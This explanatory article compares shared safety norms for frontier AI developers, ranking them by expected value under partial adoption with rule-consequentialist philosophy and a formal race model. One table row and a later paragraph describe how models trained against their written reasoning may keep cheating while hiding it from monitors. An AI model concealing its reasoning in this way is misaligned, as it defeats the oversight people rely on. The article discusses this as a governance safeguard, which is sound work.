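# Comparing shared norms for AI developers by their expected effects under wide adoption

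## What are shared norms for AI developers, and which have been proposed?

A shared norm for AI developers is a rule of conduct intended for several companies at once, whether or not a law requires it. Most such rules concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Proposals range from light requirements, such as publishing a report on the risks of each new model, to a halt in training. A code is a written set of shared norms that developers sign. A company that signs has adopted the norms, but it complies only if it does what they require.

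### One rule in three forms

A developer can require outside testing of its new models before release. If it does so regardless of what its rivals do, the rule is a unilateral policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he heads, to a stronger version of this rule. Anthropic would give outside assessors continuing access close to that of an employee, without waiting for anyone else.

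A rule is a shared norm when it applies to several developers together. For example, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies promised internal and external security tests before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing.

If the rule were law, it would bind every developer within the law's scope, including those that never agreed to it, and the state could act against a company that broke it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation of this kind. Under the proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

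Some norms combine legal requirements with company policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets each developer define its own risk thresholds. A company that violates its own framework may therefore also be breaking state law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) presents the bill's wording alongside the policies of twelve companies.

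### Why a cautious developer may not slow down alone

Suppose two equally strong developers both believe that a slower pace would be safer, and each would rather that both slowed than that both raced. If one slows alone, it loses customers and revenue, and safety improves little because its rival keeps building the models that worry them both. If its rival slows, it can profit by continuing to race. Racing looks better in either case, so both race, although both would have preferred to slow together. This is a collective action problem. Its simplest version is the prisoner's dilemma, the name Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

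This reasoning fails if one developer's caution reduces risk enough to be worthwhile for that developer, or if customers reward the careful company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, and researchers use formal models of the race to try to specify when it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, says only that racing may be against the shared interests of companies and countries if it involves cutting corners on risk management.

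Frontier developers have short leads, so one that slows down alone can lose much of its advantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead by pausing for six weeks. Anthropic still chose to delay the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, so competitive pressure does not rule out every unilateral step.

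Amodei also describes an opposing pressure, a "race to the top". Recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a stake in this account. The mechanism also seems more likely to spread a practice that is easy to copy, such as publishing a risk report, than one that delays a company by months.

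Employees of AI companies describe the dilemma in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026 and signed by 1,386 of them, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that "intense competitive pressure" makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

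The statement's signers did not commit to doing anything, so it is not itself a norm. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it asks no company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing later, not a pause. Among the signers, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao thinks the effort can work only internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had quoted OpenAI's more government-centred view that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

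### The candidate norms

According to the experts Nolan consulted, the companies want neutral government guidance that holds everyone to the same rules at the same time, and a way to verify that a slowdown is really happening. Verification matters for every shared norm, because a developer has little reason to follow a burdensome rule if it cannot tell whether its rivals are following it too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) accordingly recommends precise commitments that the public can verify.

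Many of the candidate norms already appear in some company's policy. Limits on pace are less established. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a week after the employees' statement, has the fullest set of these limits. The last three rows of the table follow its versions.

| Family | A concrete rule | What it should prevent | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders check it? |
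|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and incident reports | Assess the risks of each new frontier model and publicly disclose serious incidents | Dangers that stay hidden from governments, users and other developers | Staff time; clues for rivals about plans and costs | They can see what appears, but need inside access to judge whether it is complete |
| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | Independent experts test each model before release | A developer's mistaken or self-serving judgement of its own model | Time before release; exposure of secrets | Yes, if the testers may publish their findings |
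| If-then commitments | Do not release a model above a stated capability threshold until matching safeguards work | Dangerous capabilities arriving before protection against them | A delay of unknown length | Partly: the policy is public, but the developer usually runs the tests |
| Security of model weights | Protect the weights to a stated security level | Theft of the model by criminals or states | Vetting of staff; tighter access that slows research | Partly: full disclosure would help attackers |
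| Safeguards against misuse | Make the model refuse help with biological weapons, and monitor for attempts to get it | Attacks by users of the model | Legitimate requests refused; monitoring expenses | Largely, by trying to defeat the safeguards of a released model |
| Not penalising written reasoning | Do not train a model against what it writes in its reasoning | Models that learn to hide what they are doing | A convenient training signal; some efficiency | Only with access to training records |
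| Waiting period | Use a model in AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago | AI speeding up its own development beyond human oversight | Research with older, weaker models | With access to records of how the company uses its models |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Spend at least 70% of computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research | The same, by shrinking the research effort | Most capability research, partly offset by sales | With auditors who inspect computing use |
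| Pause | Spend all computing power on serving customers | Any further growth in frontier capabilities while it lasts | All frontier training; existing models still earn revenue | The simplest of the three limits to enforce |

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) argues that reporting on a large training run adds little burden, because companies planning one already hold most of the relevant information. The commercial risk is a harder problem, since competitors could use expected training dates and computing budgets to infer when a model will come out and roughly what it cost. Belfield proposes publishing some facts and sharing the sensitive ones only with trusted bodies such as a home government.

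An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Unlike a tester who receives only a finished model, an embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trained the model and whether the company follows its stated procedures. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and cites the banking supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An embedded evaluator can check several norms in the table that outsiders cannot check from public information, so this family of norms can also be used to enforce other families.

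In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to apply a safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability, which it may not have yet. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could enable extreme harm without further protection. The developer then adds safeguards and uses the second threshold to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. In one of OpenAI's policies, for example, a model crosses the first threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development.

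A developer can measure risk against a fixed historical standard or against the risk that other companies' models already create. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. Measuring against other companies' models avoids this but brings back the collective action problem, because if every company judges itself by what the others have released, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

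Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without its developer's safeguards. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights from Level 1 to Level 5. Belfield describes Level 5 as technically and organisationally difficult because it requires restricted hardware and software and more vetting of personnel. A company could announce that its security meets its commitments and show the details only to a government.

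Safeguards against misuse include refusals, filters and limits on who may use a model. All twelve policies in METR's comparison contained some form of them. They are hard to set at the right level because the same abilities can be useful or harmful. For example, the biology that helps with drug discovery can also help with making a weapon. A strict filter blocks some honest researchers, who may switch to a competitor with a looser one.

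The rule on written reasoning keeps that reasoning useful to monitors. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other programs can read those steps for signs of cheating or sabotage. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may keep cheating but learn not to write it down. The AI Futures Project counts the rule among the safer but more expensive ways to build AI. Breaking the rule would leave no obvious trace in the finished product.

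Limits on pace, unlike the other families of norms, act directly on the speed of development. Limits with the same name can vary widely in stringency, meaning how much they require beyond what developers would do anyway. For example, the waiting period is 14 days in the experiment that Anthropic has set itself, 60 to 90 days at first in Amodei's proposed law, and perhaps nine months in the AI Futures Project's version. The cap on computing power needs supporting rules, because a company could rent its models to an outside firm, have the firm generate training data with them, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban such purchases, along with training on customers' data. It would also require companies to publish the results of their safety research. A company that passed off capability work as safety research would then have to share it with competitors, so a regulator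 would not need to decide what counts as safety research.

The same group considered limiting risk directly, for instance by allowing each company at most a 1% chance per month of causing existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. The group thought this was the best regime in principle but that it was open to error and political abuse. By December, Lifland was arguing against using it for now. He favours a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

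Proposals from outside the group that wants limits on pace overlap a fair amount on the more ordinary rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, shared incident reports and ways to check whether safety commitments are carried out. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

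### The codes so far

Four codes have brought several leading developers under common rules, but none sets a waiting period or a cap on computing power for AI research.

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the voluntary commitments at the White House, which cover testing, weight security and public reporting.
- May 2024: sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Four more companies had joined by December 2025.
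- 2025: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice set out transparency, copyright, safety and security practices. The code is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law.
- September 2026: the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it provides for internal controls and outside audits and creates no new regulatory requirements.

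## How can norms be ranked by their effects under wide adoption?

If every frontier developer waited nine months before using its new models for AI research, development would slow far more than if every developer published a risk report. But it is much harder to imagine every developer agreeing to the wait. To rank the two norms, we have to judge each by what happens when many companies follow it, and then account for the companies that do not. Moral philosophers have long debated both steps in work on rule consequentialism.

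### Judging a rule by its general acceptance

Rule consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Act consequentialism, its main rival, judges each act by its own consequences. If a lie would do slightly more good than the truth, an act consequentialist has to approve of it. A rule consequentialist still condemns the lie if things go better when people generally accept a rule against lying.

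Even act consequentialists usually recommend deciding by rules in daily life, for reasons Brad Hooker (2020) gives in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. People often lack the information to work out which act is best, and gathering it can take more effort than the choice is worth. They also tend to underestimate how much the acts that benefit them harm others. Because everyone knows this, nobody could rely on a person who kept promises only after calculating afresh that it was best to do so. A company deciding whether its next model is safe enough to release has all of these problems.

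Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) sets out a leading modern version of rule consequentialism. This version holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the highest expected value if about 90% of people in each new generation internalised it. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3 has an expected value of 0.2.

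Internalising a rule, or accepting it, differs from complying with it. Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, explains that for Hooker, people who accept a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it, resent others who break it, and believe that these attitudes are justified. They may still break it by mistake or under temptation. A company can also sign a code that its managers do not accept, and may comply with it only while an auditor is watching.

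Accepting a rule has effects beyond those of complying with it, though early rule consequentialists counted only the results of compliance. People may feel safer simply because they know their neighbours accept a rule against violence. People also have to spend time and effort teaching and learning the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) illustrates this with two codes. Once people have accepted them, the more demanding code is worth 5 points more than the simpler one. But instilling it subtracts 7 points, against 1 for the simpler code, so the simpler code is better by 1 point overall.

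For AI norms, the corresponding burdens are negotiation, audits and new procedures. Rule consequentialists like Hooker do not count the further burden of persuading people to give up rules they already hold. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a society's attachment to sexist rules would count against replacing them. Anyone choosing which AI norm to promote this year does have to count that burden, because the companies that would need to change already have habits and investors.

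A code should be tested at 90% acceptance rather than 100% because the ideal code for a world where everyone accepted and obeyed the rules would leave out rules about punishment. Those rules would bring no benefit there, yet people would still have to learn them. But a code without them would be useless in a world with criminals. Assuming perfect compliance also undervalues checks on AI developers, such as embedded evaluators, which would lose much of their purpose if every company always kept its promises.

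### When some people reject the rule

Some rules have excellent effects if everyone follows them and disastrous effects if some people don't. Abelard Podgorski, in *Wouldn’t it be Nice?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If everybody refused to use violence, the world would be peaceful, but if most people refused and a violent minority did not, the pacifists could protect neither themselves nor anyone else. Testing rules only at 100% compliance misses this problem. It also can't distinguish pacifism from the rule "never use violence unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can", because nobody would use violence first if everyone followed either rule. An AI norm can backfire for a related reason if the companies that follow it lose ground to those that don't.

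Testing at 90% exposes some of these failures but raises the question of why 90%. Hooker wanted a rate close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for everyone, but low enough to reveal the problems rule-breakers cause. Hooker and Guy Fletcher later conceded that these reasons do not require exactly 90%. In 2006 Michael Ridge argued that nothing so important about morality should rest on an arbitrary number, and that a code chosen for 90% acceptance may give bad advice at 60%.

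Ridge's example was moral campaigning. Where 90% of people already accept good rules, trying to convert the rest looks arrogant, so the best code for that society would forbid it. Where only 60% accept them, campaigning may be a duty. Hooker and Fletcher (2008) reply in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that Hooker's code can handle both societies, because its general rules to do good for others and to prevent disasters already require campaigning where it would help enough without demanding too great a sacrifice.

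Ridge proposed evaluating each code at every level of acceptance from 0 to 100% and choosing the code with the best average. Hooker and Fletcher show that a single outlier can decide which code wins. In their example, code A is worth 100 at each of three levels of acceptance, while code B is worth −10 at two of those levels and 323 at the third, 100% acceptance. Code B wins with an average of 101, even if acceptance will never reach 100%.

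Smith suggested finding the level of acceptance at which each code would do the most good, then choosing the code that would do the most good at its best level. The people who teach a code can influence how many others accept it, so they can aim for that level. It is often below 100%, because the burden of persuading the last few people may outweigh the benefit. However, a code's best level of acceptance may be unattainable.

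Kevin Tobia argues in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* that Hooker's, Ridge's and Smith's methods all fail to properly consider how likely each level of acceptance is. Tobia would multiply a code's value at each level by the probability of reaching that level if society implemented the code, then add up the results. If a code's value is highest at an unlikely level of acceptance, that value still counts, but only in proportion to its probability. The method needs a great deal of information, but Tobia answers that people can share the work and update the estimates as they learn more.

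Timothy Miller hoped to remove the uncertainty by ranking each code together with a stated method of teaching and enforcing it, then working out the resulting level of acceptance. Tobia objects in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* that no method guarantees a particular level, and that people who set out to use one method may end up using another. Miller's idea is still useful for AI norms. A duty to test models before release, backed by inspectors, is a different proposal from the same duty without them, so a ranking should list them separately.

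Smith also raised two problems that remain whichever of these methods one uses. One is that when a rule depends on what others do, knowing that everyone follows it may not be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose three factories stand on a river, which stays clean as long as no more than one of them dumps its waste there. Burning the waste instead costs more. A rule tells each owner to burn if exactly one of the others is dumping, and otherwise to dump, since burning would then be either futile (if both others dump) or unnecessary (if neither does). Everyone is following the rule if all three dump, which leaves the river filthy, but also if one dumps and two burn, which keeps it clean.

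Conditional commitments between AI developers can have the same gap. Suppose three developers each promise to observe a waiting period if the other two do. All three keep their promise whether everybody waits or nobody does. Evaluating such a norm requires the probability that the developers will wait, which may be much lower than the probability that they will keep their promise.

The other problem is that people who reject a rule could do many different things instead. In one of Smith's constructed cases, one code beats another 175 to 160 if the rejecters follow self-interest, but loses 70 to 80 if they follow conventional morality. A rule's effects also depend on who rejects it. Podgorski's example is a rule that the wealthiest 10% of people should donate half their income, which achieves little if they are the 10% who reject it. Similarly, an AI norm may have quite different effects if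 only the leading company ignores it than if only the weakest one does.

Podgorski thinks that changing the acceptance rate cannot fix rule consequentialism. Suppose something wonderful would happen if 90% of people did a jumping jack at noon every day, but hardly anyone actually does, and as things stand a single noon jumping jack would destroy the universe. A theory that tests rules at 90% acceptance still recommends jumping. Podgorski argues that any theory that decides what one person should do by examining worlds that person cannot bring about will go wrong in some such case. If the theory instead lets the actual effects of each act override everything else, it risks collapsing into act consequentialism.

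Rumbold (2024) surveys the replies in *The ideal worlds objection* and finds that they have problems of their own. In a companion article, *Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?*, Rumbold (2024) argues that a recent reformulation by Caleb Perl also fails.

These objections are a serious problem for a developer that reasons, "this rule would be best if everyone followed it, so we must follow it now". They matter much less to a government or campaign group deciding which norm to promote, because it can estimate the actual consequences of promoting each norm, allowing for the chance that few companies will comply, without believing that ideal rules determine right and wrong.

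### Principles for developers in a race

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders applies rule consequentialism to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly most things a human can. Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for systems smarter than most people. Saunders cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had plausible consequentialist arguments both for joining and for using the bomb. Saunders distrusts such arguments when the people making them may be biased, misinformed or manipulated, and thinks it is better to ask "what rules would be good for people to adopt" in a similar situation.

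A discussion inside OpenAI prompted this. The first draft of the company's framework for dangerous capabilities did not specify whether OpenAI would release a system it had rated a "Critical" risk. When Saunders and others objected, a senior executive asked whether Saunders could not imagine a situation in which releasing one would be right. The executive was considering a single decision, while Saunders wanted a rule that would hold even when the company was confident in its own judgment. OpenAI then committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk.

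Saunders proposes eight principles, beginning with two about decisions that could lead to disaster:

- Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow.
- Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Estimated benefits only 1.1 times the costs would not justify the risk. Benefits ten times the costs might, if the estimates are unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

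Four more apply to a developer that is racing, which Saunders defines as doing something otherwise harmful because it would be better for the world to win than to let a rival win:

- Have an exit strategy, with written conditions for stopping. One such condition is a lead so large that there is no need to go faster.
- Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
- Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
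- Seriously attempt alternatives, such as negotiation, even if they seem unlikely to succeed.

The remaining two principles are to avoid giving power to unaccountable people or structures, and to notice when one can no longer uphold one's principles. Saunders, who eventually resigned from OpenAI, thinks the safest default in that case is to leave.

The four racing principles assume that some rivals will not cooperate, so a developer could use them without waiting for general agreement. They would probably do more good if they spread. If every company checked how close its rivals were before speeding up, fewer would speed up because of a rumour. Ranking the principles against each other, or against the norms in the earlier table, would still require estimating how many developers would follow each one and what would happen as a result.

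### The expected value of a norm

Tobia's formula needs little change for this purpose. Coverage, the share of frontier AI development that complies with a norm, takes the place of acceptance:

**EV(N) = Σ P(c | N) × V(N, c)**

N is the norm and c is a level of coverage. P(c | N) is the probability of reaching that coverage if people promote the norm. V(N, c) is the value of the outcome at that coverage, compared with promoting no norm. Σ means adding up the products for every level of coverage from 0 to 100%.

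A norm's stringency affects both parts of the formula, because a stricter norm will often do more good at full coverage but fewer companies will follow it. V should include the cost of negotiating and enforcing the norm and any reassurance it gives to rivals. V also has to be an average over the different groups of companies that could make up a given level of coverage, since 70% coverage might or might not include the leader.

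This example uses three norms with invented values, measured in points of risk reduction. For simplicity, it assumes that either all developers comply or only some do.

| Norm (invented figures) | Value if all comply | Value if some comply | Chance that all comply | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Embedded evaluators | 30 | 8 | 0.5 | 19 |
| Long waiting period | 60 | −10 | 0.1 | −3 |

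The expected effect of the waiting period is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (−10) = 6 − 9 = −3. The full-adoption ranking, which assumes everyone complies, puts the waiting period first, the evaluators second and the reports third. The expected ranking puts the evaluators first, the reports second and the waiting period last.

If p is the probability of universal compliance, the waiting period's expected value is 60p − 10(1 − p), or 70p − 10. This exceeds the evaluators' expected value of 19 only if p is above about 0.41, and exceeds that of the risk reports only if p is above about 0.27.

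If partial compliance did no harm, changing the −10 to 0, the waiting period's expected value would be 6, still the lowest of the three. The harm from partial compliance is therefore not the main reason the waiting period does badly here. With a 10% chance of universal compliance, the waiting period could beat the evaluators only if its value under partial compliance were more than 14.4 points, nearly twice the evaluators' value in the same case.

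The philosophers' methods rank different norms first. Smith's method ranks the waiting period first because it has the highest peak. Ridge's does too, because a plain average of the two columns of values gives the waiting period 25, the evaluators 19 and the reports 7. Tobia's method ranks the evaluators first, as does a cautious rule that Tobia calls maximin, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, which helps when people cannot agree on how many companies would comply.

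### What counts as a good outcome

Measuring a norm only in points of risk reduction leaves out much of what people care about. A fuller measure has to include at least the catastrophes the norm averts, the benefits of AI it delays, the lead careful developers lose to less careful ones, and the power it concentrates in whoever enforces it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses all four in an essay on restraining AI capabilities.

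The case for restraint is that safety research takes time. If developers build each generation of AI before anyone knows how to control it, people may lose control of it and humanity could die out. How strong this argument is depends on how likely one thinks such a catastrophe is. For someone who considers it a fantasy, waiting has almost nothing but drawbacks. Carlsmith sets that view aside, but suggests that people who hold it ask themselves what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the risk.

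Delay would make people alive now wait for whatever safe advanced AI could offer. Carlsmith adds that it could leave civilisation exposed for longer to other threats to its survival. Suppose someone thinks these harms make a year's delay as bad as adding 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. They should support a one-year pause only if it cuts that chance by more than 2 points, leaving aside the pause's other downsides. Someone who thinks a year's delay is only as bad as adding a tenth of a point will support many more pauses.

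Carlsmith uses a race between two countries to illustrate why a lead matters. Suppose one country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush anyway, holding back adds 10 percentage points to the risk and gives up influence over the world that follows. If the rival holds back too, rushing adds 40 points.

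Whether those 40 points are decisive depends on how much the country wants to be in charge. If a surviving world under its own leadership is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, rushing while the rival holds back is worth 50. Mutual restraint is worth 90% of the value the country places on a surviving world that neither side dominates, so restraint is better if that value is above about 56. A government that put it at 50 would prefer to rush while the rival holds back, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

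Concentration of power becomes a concern mainly when restraint has to bind many actors. A single company that slows down gives nobody new powers, but restraining every country's AI development requires an authority that can inspect and punish, and no world government exists to do this. Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI.

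People who believe AI is dangerous can still conclude that a pause would do more harm than good. A pause in some countries could hand the lead to authoritarian governments that ignore it. A worldwide pause might avoid this, but enforcing it would require giving someone dangerous powers. AI progress could build up during the pause and then reach a society that had not adapted to it. A badly run pause could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. A ban on nearly all AI development might stop some of the safety research the pause was meant to allow time for.

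Carlsmith accepts that these arguments could outweigh the case for the available kinds of restraint, even while a significant risk from AI remains. On present evidence, though, Carlsmith favours trying hard to gain the ability to slow down, and thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a real difference. Carlsmith replies that opponents who admit humanity might need restraint to survive are in effect planning to die in the scenarios where it does. This is a strong argument for having the option to pause, but a weaker one for pausing now, because that depends on how likely those scenarios are and whether a pause would work as intended in practice.

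Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, which amounts to an objection to each part of the formula. If a pause is not feasible, the probability of high coverage is low, and if it is not desirable, its value is low even at full coverage, which better enforcement would not change. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, has to answer both objections.

The same kind of disagreement can change the result of the invented example. A critic might subtract 20 points from the waiting period's value under universal compliance, to account for delayed benefits and concentrated power. The waiting period would then need a chance of universal compliance above 0.58, up from 0.41, to beat the evaluators. A critic who subtracted 45 points would rank it below the evaluators even if universal compliance were certain. Someone who instead raised the value from 60 points to 120 would need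 a chance of only about 0.22. Risk reports and embedded evaluators delay AI much less, so people who disagree about the value of delay have less reason to disagree about them.

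## How does a norm's effect change with the number of developers who follow it?

The invented example with three norms used an assumed value for partial compliance. In practice, that value depends on how the harm occurs and how rivals react.

### Three shapes

Suppose five equally capable developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a norm removes that risk for any developer that follows it. The total risk is about 10% per year without the norm, and each developer that follows it lowers the total by about 2 percentage points. The reduction is proportional to the number of developers that follow the norm, so four achieve about four-fifths of what five would.

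Suppose a terrorist wants a model's help with a weapon, and the norm is a safeguard that makes models refuse. If four of five developers install it, the terrorist uses the fifth developer's model, so most of the benefit comes only when the fifth installs it too.

Economists know both patterns from the study of public goods, which are things like clean air that everyone can enjoy at once. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good can equal the smallest individual contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot), rather than the sum. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* gives protection against hijacking and contagious disease as examples of the weakest link. Published safety research is closer to best-shot, because when one developer solves a problem, it is solved for all of them.

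A norm has the weakest-link shape when the danger moves to the company that breaks the norm, as the terrorist does. It isn't enough that any one company could cause the catastrophe. That was also true in the first example, where four companies following the norm still cut the risk from about 10% to 2%.

The difference is large when compliance is uncertain. If each of the five developers independently complies with probability 0.9, a proportional norm delivers 90% of its full benefit on average, while a strict weakest-link norm delivers 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the probability is 0.5, the figures are 50% and 3%.

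Developers influence each other's decisions. A norm is self-reinforcing if each developer that adopts it makes others more likely to do so. Suppose there are five developers. The first will adopt a norm unprompted, the second once one other has adopted it, the third once two have, and so on. All five end up adopting it. If the second developer instead waits for two others, adoption stops at one. Small differences in willingness can therefore determine whether almost no developers adopt a norm or all of them do.

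The proportional and weakest-link shapes affect the value of each level of coverage in the expected-value formula, while self-reinforcement affects the probability of each level. A norm can therefore be both weakest-link and self-reinforcing, which is much better than being weakest-link alone. If the five developers always move together, with a 50% chance that all comply and a 50% chance that none does, the weakest-link norm delivers half its benefit on average, instead of the 3% it would deliver if each had an independent 50% chance of complying.

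Weakest-link norms also leave less room for free-riding, because a developer that doesn't do its part loses the benefit along with everyone else. But uncertainty about the required effort can also make them fail. In the experiments in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly how high it was. This uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody could make up for one low contributor. Non-binding pledges improved the groups' chances, and helped most under that rule.

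### Which norms have which shape

The table sorts the candidate norms by these two questions. The entries are judgements about how each harm arises, not measurements.

| Norm | Effect of partial coverage | Does one complier encourage the next? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and incident reports | Proportional: each report covers one company's models, though an incident can warn everyone | Yes: reports are cheap and visible |
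| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | Proportional for faults in the models they examine | Yes: evaluators can also show rivals that a company is keeping its other promises |
| If-then commitments | Proportional against accidents, weakest-link against misuse | Weakly: a delay hurts most when a rival has already released its model |
| Security of model weights | Weakest-link among developers with similar models | Weakly: rivals see little of it |
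| Safeguards against misuse | Weakest-link | Weakly: strict filters send customers elsewhere |
| Not penalising written reasoning | Proportional: each company keeps its own models easier to monitor | Weakly: compliance is hard to see |
| Waiting period, computing cap or pause | Weakest-link, softened by the time a defector needs to catch up | Only if rivals can see compliance and take the risk seriously |

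*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) supports the entry on misuse: one company's strong security gives limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, since a thief can choose the least protected company. In both cases, a lax company adds risk only if its model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, so one that is two years behind the frontier does less damage than one that leads it.

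Limits on pace work differently, because who complies can matter more than how many do. Suppose every developer but one pauses. If the one that continues is three months behind the leader, the frontier stands still for about three months and then advances at that developer's speed, and the companies that paused lose their lead. If the one that continues is the leader, the pause doesn't delay the frontier at all. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) makes the related argument that AI safety needs broad cooperation, but that this must not dilute the accountability of the developers and states with the most power.

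### Racing to the precipice

An early formal model of this kind of race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Its rules are short:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
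3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

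Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity, so its expected gain is εse/µ. With n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the risk of disaster rises by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). If that value is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity.

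If each team knows its own capability, strong teams take more precautions than weak ones. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows: its s is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
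|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

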